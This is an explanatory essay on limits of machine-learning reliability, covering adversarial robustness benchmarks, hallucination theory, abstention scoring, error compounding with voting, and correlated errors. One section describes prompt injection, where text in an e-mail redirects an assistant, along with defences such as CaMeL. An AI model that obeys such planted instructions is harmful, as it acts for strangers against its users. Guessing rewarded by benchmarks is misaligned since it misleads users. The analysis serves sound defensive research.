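Robust accuracy has risen by 30 percentage points since 2018, but the leading model still fails on more than a quarter of the images. The tests include only some of the attacks an opponent might try, so these figures are upper limits on true robustness. One later model, which adds a component meant to improve the leading one, scored 75.28% in the automated test but 73.10% in an evaluation tailored to that component. The second score is below the leading model's, and RobustBench ranks the later model second.

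Many defences withstand the attacks their designers tried but fail once an attacker adapts to them. This is a reason for caution about *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which reports 76.4% for another component added to the same leading model. The paper acknowledges that the design makes standard attacks less effective, and it uses a stronger evaluation built for that design. But this evaluation gave the unmodified model 74.1% instead of 73.71%, and people who did not design the defence still need to test the result.

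Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary classifier, which is 99.5% accurate. On average, the robust models were 12 percentage points less accurate, and the ten most robust were about 6 points less accurate. Part of this difference comes from weaker network designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on average.

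Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the ordinary classifier misclassifies 0.5% of unaltered images and every attacked one, while the leading robust model misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images and 26.3% of attacked ones. The robust model makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 7% of all images come from attackers. If a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, the robust model becomes the better choice at a much lower share of attacks.

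### The predicted ceiling and altered labels

The leading model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The team fitted formulas like Chinchilla's, with an added term for the quality of synthetic images, to many smaller training runs, then trained the model largely on synthetic images. From these formulas, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic data. Reaching the human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the leading model needed.

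The human accuracy figure, 90.46%, is an average for three members of the research team. They classified only the 2,629 altered images that the model had got wrong, and the researchers assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right. They judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed the object named in its label. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong object as the model.

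If an altered image now shows a different animal, its correct label has changed, so it is not strictly an adversarial example. But the benchmark still scores it against the old label. The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, so they could account for most of the difference between the 90% ceiling and 100%. They explain almost none of the gap between the model and people, which is about 17 points with or without them. Removing them raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human figure from 90.5% to 96.5%.

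The share of the ceiling that comes from spoiled labels is uncertain. The people also misclassified more than a tenth of the same 2,629 images before they were altered, so some of the 727 were probably ambiguous to begin with. The alterations were designed to fool the model, and people might do worse against ones designed to fool people. The close match between the two 90% figures is also weak evidence, because the human figure depends on which images happened to fool one network.

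The predicted ceiling, like the constant E for language models, is extrapolated from one family of networks and one method of training. Bartoldson and colleagues do not present it as a limit for all methods. They call for more efficient training, better network designs, and attacks that must leave the right answer unchanged. Only the last would remove the part of the ceiling caused by invalid images, since no classifier can reliably give the old label to an image that now shows something else.

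### Instructions hidden in text

Attackers use a different kind of input against language models, one for which nobody has a natural measure of a "small" change. An assistant that summarises e-mails receives them in the same prompt as its instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, the sender of an e-mail can redirect the assistant by including text that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker does not need access to the assistant, only a way to place text where the assistant will read it.

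In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that this weakness may be permanent. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely, because a database can accept a command and its data separately and will then never run the data. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, whether the earlier ones came from the developer or from a stranger.

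Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to prioritize the real instructions, or filter suspicious content. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between data and instructions that the technology lacks. These measures can make attacks harder, but attackers have endless ways to reword the phrases that a filter blocks. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant whose authority outsiders may always be able to misuse. He concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

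OpenAI similarly says that prompt injection against its browser agent ChatGPT Atlas will probably never disappear completely, according to Techzine's *OpenAI*. The company compares it to online fraud, in which criminals keep adapting to new defences. OpenAI trains an automated attacker to find weaknesses before others do. This can make successful attacks rarer and get weaknesses fixed sooner, but it cannot show that none are left.

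The NCSC's argument is about how current models work and is not an impossibility proof. A model without a built-in boundary can still learn one, and models do learn to ignore many planted instructions. However, a learned boundary can be right for almost all texts and still fail on the few that an attacker looks for. The argument is therefore a convincing reason not to rely on the model alone for security. It includes no estimate of how often attacks succeed, and it does not apply to a system if outside text cannot influence what it does.

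### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The NCSC recommends concentrating on safeguards outside the model that restrict its actions. David C quotes a rule that a model reading text from someone should have only that person's privileges while it does so. An assistant reading a stranger's e-mail could then do only what the stranger could do. This would limit many assistants, whose purpose is to read outside text and then act for their owner. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

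*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less drastic separation. Its system, CaMeL, uses two language models and an ordinary program. The first model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as code, for example to find the notes of the last meeting, extract an address from them and send a document there. The program carries out the plan, and the second model reads the notes and extracts the address but cannot call any tools. Text in the notes can therefore change the address, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

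A false address could still send a private document to the wrong person. The program therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, it checks these records against fixed rules, and it can block the action or ask the user to confirm it. These checks do not depend on either model recognising an attack. The security guarantee holds even if outside text completely misleads the second model, as long as the program has no faults and the rules cover the harm.

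Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for assistants that handle e-mail, bank accounts, travel bookings and the like. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for the same kind of assistant without protection. Some loss is unavoidable in this design. For example, if a user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's e-mail requests, the first model cannot write a full plan without seeing the e-mail. Users also have to set rules and confirm actions.

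Nobody can currently guarantee that untrusted text will not steer a system's actions when the same model reads the text and chooses the actions. CaMeL removes this condition for many tasks by giving the two jobs to separate models. This has measured drawbacks and does not make either model more robust.

The separation protects actions, but it cannot protect a judgement that has to depend on the untrusted text. Suppose a company uses a language model to score job applications. The separation can ensure that an application never causes the system to send an e-mail or open another candidate's file, but the score still has to depend on what the applicant wrote. An applicant can try to manipulate the score through that text, so the company needs some other check, such as a person who reads the applications.

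## False statements by language models: unavoidable or avoidable

A language model can make false statements without any attacker. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

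Researchers disagree about whether such hallucinations are avoidable, but the two positions are compatible. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that every language model that has to answer will sometimes hallucinate, though the proof does not show how often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) lists inevitability among the common misconceptions, because a model can decline to answer.

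### A truth built from the models' own answers

Xu and colleagues treat a model as a computer program that returns an answer to every question, and they assume that each question has exactly one right answer. Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number the questions and the models, with a separate number for each stage of a model's training. They then define the right answer to question k as an answer that none of the first k models gives to it. In the table, every answer is a number, and the right one is the smallest whole number that none of those k models gives.

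| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Model 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Right answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Model 1 is wrong on every question, model 2 is wrong on every question from the second onward, and so on. A model may get some early questions right, as model 4 does with questions 1 and 3, but each model on the list is wrong on infinitely many. The proof uses only the models' answers, so it applies regardless of their size, design or training data.

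Xu and colleagues' proof constructs the right answers to contradict the models, whereas Adam Kalai's birthday does not depend on what any model answers. The proof shows that for every list of models there is some set of right answers that none of them fully matches, but it gives no reason to think that the real world's answers are such a set. It therefore does not follow, as Xu and colleagues conclude, that hallucination is also unavoidable in practice because their formal world is part of the real one.

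The proof also needs a list that a program can generate. Another program can then compute the last row of the table, so a model that answers every question correctly exists but isn't on the list. No program can list exactly those programs that always return an answer, because the program for the last row would then have to be on the list and contradict itself. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) constructs a single truth on which all possible models fail, but no program can compute that truth, since such a program would be a model without errors.

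Xu and colleagues also give examples of tasks that take too much computing time. One is to list every string of 100 letters that uses only a and b. There are about 10^30 of these strings, and no existing model could write them all out. A sensible model would reply that the list is too long. This is true, but it counts as a hallucination under their formal definition, which covers any output other than the one right answer. In their discussion, however, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not apply to models that get information about the right answers from outside their training examples, such as from a database.

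### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still err as rarely as the toy classifier. Suppose question k in the table has probability 1/2^k of being asked. By the proof, model 21 is wrong on every question from number 21 on, but these questions have a total probability of only 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a training method can bring the hallucination rate below any chosen level, whatever the truth is and however often people ask each question, provided that the training data are good and plentiful enough. The method only memorises the questions in the data with their answers, and returns an empty text for any other question. It works because very long questions are rare, and a large enough sample contains nearly all the short ones that people ask with any frequency. This holds even if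 no program can compute the whole truth, because a program can always store a finite table.

"Good enough" means that every answer in the training data is acceptable and that the questions come from the same distribution as in later use. "Plentiful enough" means an impractically large amount. If questions are written in a 27-character alphabet and 99.5% of them are at most 20 characters long, the formula requires more than 10^34 examples to reach an error rate of 1%. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about the structure of language, the amount any method needs must grow exponentially with the length of the questions.

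They argue that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people actually encounter, so a wrong birthday must come from the data or the method. This is convincing because they accept all the premises of the diagonal argument and still get an error rate close to zero. If an empty text counts as abstention instead of an error, the memoriser never makes a false statement, though they do not recommend memorisation in practice.

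### Broader claims of impossibility

Mohsin and colleagues go further, arguing that because every model fails on infinitely many inputs, language models without hallucinations are mathematically impossible and hallucination is pervasive. Their printed proof of infinitely many failures contains a slip. On question k, it contradicts the model whose number is the remainder of k divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. Xu and colleagues do prove the claim, but the theorem does not show how often models fail, so it does not support the word "pervasive".

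Another of their arguments uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. A model that answers yes or no to all such questions must therefore be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong only finitely often, a programmer could add a list of corrections and solve the halting problem. This proof is sound, and users do ask chatbots whether a loop in their code will end.

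However, it leaves out a third answer. A simple tool could run the program for a million steps, answer "yes" if it stops in that time, and otherwise answer "I don't know". This tool is never wrong, but it leaves many questions unanswered. Any tool for an undecidable problem must therefore either make errors or sometimes decline to answer. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge this choice, but treat declining to answer as a different kind of failure.

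They also argue that a model of limited size cannot store in its parameters an unlimited number of facts that follow no pattern, just as it cannot predict random labels. This is correct, but a model that can look the facts up does not need to store them.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats the parts of a network as bidders that compete to influence the answer. The paper proves that if they all hold a relevant fact and compete over it, no way of combining their reports can meet four conditions at once: the parts report their knowledge truthfully, the answer adds no confidence beyond what they supplied, every relevant part stays involved, and the answer is the best that their knowledge allows. The theorem establishes an excess of confidence, which can accompany a correct answer. Karpowicz states that it does not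 prove the output must be false, so the result is narrower than the title suggests.

### Why training on true text leads to false statements

The statistical theorems are more informative because they give a rate. Kalai and Vempala study arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They call a model calibrated if it produces statements about as often as such statements occur in real text. The missing mass is the rate at which facts absent from the training sample occur in real text, so a calibrated model must produce new statements at about that rate. The model cannot distinguish new truths from new falsehoods, and far more false statements than true ones are possible, so nearly all of its new statements are false.

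With a probability of at least 99%, and if no unseen statement is more likely to be true or to turn up than another,

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300·F/H − 7/√n.

Here F is the number of true statements of this kind, H is the number of possible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The share of facts seen once is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. For lunches, F/H is negligible, and the last term is 0.7 percentage points when n is one million.

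Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not show that hallucination is inevitable. It does not apply to facts that follow a rule, such as sums, or to facts that usually appear several times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles. The invented references that chatbots became notorious for must therefore have some other cause, such as a model too small to store all the titles.

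Kalai and colleagues extended this work in 2025 by relating false statements to a simpler task, in which a classifier must tell whether a given text is valid. Half of the test cases are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are false texts drawn evenly from all plausible ones. Any language model can serve as this classifier. It accepts a text if it would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is

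err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The symbols have the following meanings.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | probability that the model generates a false text |
| err_iiv | error rate of the model as a classifier ("is it valid") |
| \|V\| | number of valid texts |
| \|E\| | number of plausible false texts |
| δ | difference between how often the model generates the texts it accepts and how often they occur in the training distribution |

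The proof starts from the fact that twice the classification error equals the share of valid text that the model rejects plus the share of false texts that it accepts. Each accepted false text has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates accepted false texts at least as often as their share of all false texts. The share of valid text that the model rejects differs by at most δ from how often it generates rejected texts. The rejected texts are false texts and at most |V| valid ones, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding these bounds gives the theorem.

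Birthdays are the paper's main example. For questions, |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, and |E| the smallest number of false ones. A birthday question has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once. About 20% of the questions then concern people whose birthdays never appeared. If the training data always name a date, a calibrated model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability for these people. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects all the dates, including the right one. It thus misclassifies 20% of the valid half of the test and none of the false half, which makes err_iiv 10%. If the model is right about everyone else, δ is zero and

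err ≥ 2 · 10% − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 19.5%.

The true figure is 20% · 364/365, or 19.9%, so the bound is nearly exact. Computing the bound from the observed share of facts seen once requires a further allowance for chance, about 0.5 percentage points for a billion training examples and 12 for a million.

If the same model instead answers "I don't know" for the people it has never seen, it makes no false statements. Its classification error is still 10%, but δ rises to 20% because in a fifth of cases the model gives an answer that never occurs in the training data. The bound falls below zero, so it no longer implies any false statements.

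Ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, works against this solution. If δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted answers by a common factor and rescaling would reduce the loss, so training pushes δ towards zero. Developers can counteract this in later training. In OpenAI's measurements, which both papers reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before such training and less calibrated afterwards.

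The loss of calibration has a drawback, because a model needs reliable confidence estimates to decide when to abstain. In principle, it can have these without copying the frequencies of text. A model that gives a date a 30% chance of being right can answer "I don't know" instead of naming the date in 30% of its answers. According to OpenAI, estimating confidence can take far less computing than being accurate. A small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in that language, whereas one with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

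### New statements and more data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identified a simpler property than calibration that makes hallucination unavoidable in the framework of Kalai and Vempala. They say a model innovates if it ever produces a statement that is absent from its training data. A model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates. Any model that hallucinates must also innovate, because the framework assumes that the training data contain no false statements.

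Let I be the probability that the model produces an unseen statement, K the largest possible number of true statements, and U the number of unseen ones. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ I · (1 − 100K/U).

If a million statements are true and a trillion are unseen, at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false. The formula for this bound does not include the number of training examples. The comparable bound by Kalai and Vempala gives no useful limit once that number exceeds about U/K, the ratio of unseen to true statements (a million in this example), so it remained possible that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava rule this out for a model that keeps producing new statements at the same rate. More data can still help indirectly, because a calibrated model produces new statements less often as the missing mass shrinks.

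The result depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for lunches and birthdays but not for arithmetic. A model that has never seen the sum 48,213 + 7,706 can still compute that it is 55,919. The framework also counts a statement as true only if the source of the training data can produce it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a fact missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination.

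Das and Srivastava tested the link with very simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new sentences closely tracked the share of sentences that people and other language models rejected as reviews. This supports the link only weakly, because the judges assessed whether a sentence could be a review, not whether it was true. They suggest that feedback on the truth of a model's output could reduce hallucinations even if the model keeps producing new statements.

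### Looking facts up

The assumption that a model answers from memory alone does not hold if its designer lets it consult a database or search engine. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database built entirely from the training data can help, because a model may fail to store some of that data. These sources can also contain facts missing from the training data.

A search cannot supply facts that nobody has recorded, and some errors are not caused by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer, 1, can be found by counting the letters in the question, so a search would not have helped.

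Karpowicz proves conditions under which software can check whether a given body of evidence supports an answer. Such a check can pass a false answer if the evidence is wrong, and it can reject a true answer that the evidence does not mention.

### Grading that rewards guesses

When a search finds nothing, the model still has to choose between guessing and admitting that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests push developers towards building models that guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. They examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

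The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level that the test states in advance. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds t and abstaining when it does not. At t = 50% the penalty is one point, and a random birthday loses 0.99 points on average.

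Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because a few special tests for hallucination would have little influence compared with all the others. They also want each question to state the threshold t. If it were left unstated, a cautious model would score best under some penalties and a bold one under others, and developers could not agree on which to build. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm from a wrong answer. The designers of a general benchmark cannot know that harm, but the designer of a particular product can often estimate it. A sensible threshold is much higher for drug doses than for a pub quiz.

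### The price in unanswered questions

A model that abstains also withholds some answers that would have been right. The table shows this for an imaginary model whose confidence always matches how often it is right and is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
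| 50% | 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 3 | 25% | 21.9% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

At a threshold of 90%, wrong answers become a hundred times rarer, but the model leaves nine questions in ten unanswered, including 81% of those it would have answered correctly. Better knowledge reduces this loss because it moves more questions above the threshold.

OpenAI published a real comparison in September 2025, based on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

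| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better than gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gave 2 fewer right answers per 100 questions but also 49 fewer wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses even 5% of the points a right one earns, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. The two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so abstention may not account for the whole improvement.

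More than half of the answers the newer model gave were still wrong (26 out of 48). With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, while a program that always says "I don't know" would score 0. OpenAI chose both the test and the models, and has since released newer models, so the comparison is better evidence that abstention can change error rates than evidence of how often current chatbots are wrong.

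A model can give part of a longer answer instead of all or none of it. If a biography contains 50 statements, each with a 98% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the whole text is free of errors only 36% of the time. Refusing to write it would withhold 49 true statements on average, whereas leaving out the doubtful statements could remove most of the errors. Karpowicz gives the example of a question about the outcome of talks between two countries. A model may have information about the trade agreement they were negotiating but not about how the talks ended. Its answer can then describe the negotiations and state that it has no information about the outcome.

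Caution also narrows what a model can produce. Kalai and colleagues cite two theoretical works on this trade-off between validity and breadth, one by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas and the other by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

Suppose a model has seen the numbers 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the valid numbers may be either the powers of two or all multiples of four. It can safely continue with 64 and 128, which are valid in both cases. Producing 12 would risk an error, but a model that avoids it will omit a valid number if all multiples of four are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can eventually produce only new and valid output even though it never learns for certain which rule is true. This does not contradict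 Das and Srivastava, because random birthdays follow no rule that would make some continuations safe.

Kalai and colleagues describe an extremely cautious system that combines a database of answers to fixed questions with a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers everything else with "I don't know". If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates, but it cannot draft a letter or summarise a report.

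## Limits that belonged to one design and were removed

A language model that multiplies unreliably can pass the numbers to a calculator, and the system then gives the right product without any change to the model. Several well-known arguments for inherent limits assume that a model has no tools, that it answers in a single pass, or that nothing checks its intermediate results. Engineers can often change these conditions, so an argument that depends on one of them establishes a limit of one design rather than of learned models in general.

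### A fixed number of layers

Most language models are transformers, networks that send every token through the same fixed number of layers. In his lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the computer scientist Yann LeCun criticised them for performing a constant number of computational steps between input and output, however hard the question is.

Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, and someone repeatedly swaps two of the cups. A person given a written list of the swaps can find the ball by tracking its position one swap at a time. A transformer that answers immediately has to do this work in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

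*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier proofs that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, the cup problem is outside this class.

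Every one-pass transformer must therefore fail on some sufficiently long list of swaps, but that list may be longer than anyone would write. A network can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes only ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, few enough for a network with dozens of layers. Training may not find this shortcut, and nobody knows one for some other problems, such as deciding whether a long set of if–then rules contradicts itself.

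The limit changes if the model can write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In the cups example, it can write down the ball's position after every swap. Each new position depends only on the previous position and the latest swap, so a single pass is enough to find it. Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps.

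| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | at most the problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most problems that need very little working memory; no known example of a gain |
| about n | every problem like the cups, in which a fixed number of states change step by step |
| about n² | also whether a network of one-way streets connects two places |
| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |

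In the proof, each written token represents one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads or writes one cell at a time. A transformer cannot overwrite its earlier text, so it must reconstruct the tape. It adds up all recorded moves to find the current cell, then looks up the latest step that wrote there. This construction needs an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens), a slightly modified network, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result by Li and colleagues that writing out steps also lets fixed-precision networks solve inherently sequential problems.

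Both results show that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them. Even with such parameters, a long calculation may take more tokens than anyone will pay for. Tools can reduce the number of tokens needed. If a model can write and run a program that follows the ball, the program is equally short for a hundred swaps and for a million.

Some limits remain even with tools and unlimited text. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no bound on its written steps can simulate any Turing machine. It therefore has the same limits as Turing machines, including being unable to solve the halting problem.

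### Errors that compound

LeCun's better-known argument concerns the length of an answer. A language model writes one token at a time and reads its own earlier tokens as input. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong (e = 1%), 37% of answers with 100 tokens would be correct, but only one in 23,000 with 1,000 tokens. LeCun concludes in his 2024 slides that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025) repeats this conclusion but adds the condition "assuming independence of errors".

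Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes the error probability is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The last assumption matters most. Suppose a model writes 7 × 8 = 54, then corrects it to 56. Its final answer can still be right, so by LeCun's definition writing 54 did not take the output outside the set of correct answers. The e in the formula is then lower than the rate of visible slips, and nobody can infer it from that rate. A comment in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the same point about written reasoning, in which the probability of a wrong answer can rise and then fall.

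Miranda suggests an alternative model with two states, on track and off track. Suppose the reasoning has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 20% chance of returning at each step. As the text gets longer, the share of time it spends on track approaches 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. Miranda proposes testing which curve fits real systems whose steps are verified by a proof checker, but gives no results.

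Theory alone cannot settle whether errors compound. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) uses bounds from research on imitation learning. With an error rate of 1% per step over 100 steps, the expected total is 1 error if errors don't cause further errors, and up to about 100 if each one makes the following steps worse. Majumdar also derives a decline in accuracy with length, but assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

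A system can also catch errors that the model itself does not notice. Suppose it makes three independent attempts at every step and takes the majority answer. With an error rate of 1% per attempt, at least two attempts are wrong with probability

3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

Over 100 steps, the success rate rises from 37% to 97%. If a tenth of the errors are shared, meaning that all three attempts make them together, voting cannot remove them, and they alone cause an error in 0.1% of steps. The success rate over 100 steps then cannot exceed 0.999^100, or about 90%, however many attempts the system makes. Over 1,000 steps, the limit falls to 37%.

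### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. Earlier experiments had found that language models working alone usually solved five or six disks but failed almost completely on larger stacks. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take at least 1,048,575 moves.

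Their system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for each move. The call contains a general strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call. For each move, the system collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

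p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly what the team measured for short answers, requiring a lead of two votes results in the wrong move about once in a million steps, which leaves a 35% chance of a perfect run. Requiring a lead of three reduces wrong moves to one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. The team chose k = 3 and the small model gpt-4.1-mini, and the system completed the puzzle without error.

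This took more than three million calls, because each move needs at least three votes. The expected cost grows as s·ln s for a task of s steps, so a task twice as long costs only slightly more than twice as much. Splitting the task into single moves is essential. If each call made 1,000 moves with an error rate of 1% per move, the cost would rise more than ten thousandfold by the paper's formula, because two long answers would hardly ever match. The team estimated that the small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models it considered.

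The experiment shows that reliable long runs do not require a major redesign of the model, since MAKER uses an ordinary language model and changes only the system around it. But the puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers knew the right move at every position, so they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps, choose k accordingly and confirm afterwards that the run was perfect. Correct answers to the same step are also identical, so a simple program could count the votes. A legal brief has neither advantage, because two good versions of a paragraph would differ in wording and there is no answer key to check them against.

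The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether a system can carry out a plan, not make one. They concede that a short conventional program solves the puzzle. They leave open whether important real problems can be split into such small steps, and expect that planning steps may involve some irreducible uncertainty.

Voting also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. If a wrong answer has a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it only 2% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues found some steps that were much harder for the model than the others, for no apparent reason, including one that took 18 rounds of voting.

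If errors had been independent, the first two answers to a step would both have been wrong at most once or twice in the whole run. Both were wrong much more often when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. MAKER therefore discarded both kinds and asked again, which removed some of the shared errors. The problem had not appeared in a preliminary test, where two sets of answers to the same 10,000 steps had no errors in common, but at one error in a thousand, each set would contain only about ten errors.

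### Different programs and models with the same mistakes

Using different models instead of one might make errors more independent. Software engineers proposed this for ordinary programs in 1978 as N-version programming. Several people write a program to the same specification, and a voting program selects the majority output. If the programs fail independently, the combination is far more reliable than any one of them.

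Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

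Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet in some tests, eight programs failed on the same input. If programs with such low failure rates failed independently, the chance of even one such test in a million would be less than one in a billion. Knight and Leveson had suspected from the start that people make the same mistakes in the difficult parts of a problem even when they work separately. In a conclusion quoted on Jack Ganssle's blog, they rejected independence of failures at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem.

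Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment used one problem and mostly student programmers, so the number of joint failures may not carry over to other software. It does show that separate development does not guarantee independence. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

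Several versions can still be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This catches every error that only one program makes, and a stopped train is usually safe. It misses errors that both programs make in the same way.

Language models have made extra versions of a program easier to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with writing many versions. But language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many pairs of models on multiple-choice benchmarks. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors,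 so replacing weak models with strong ones can lower the error rate but leave fewer errors that voting can correct.

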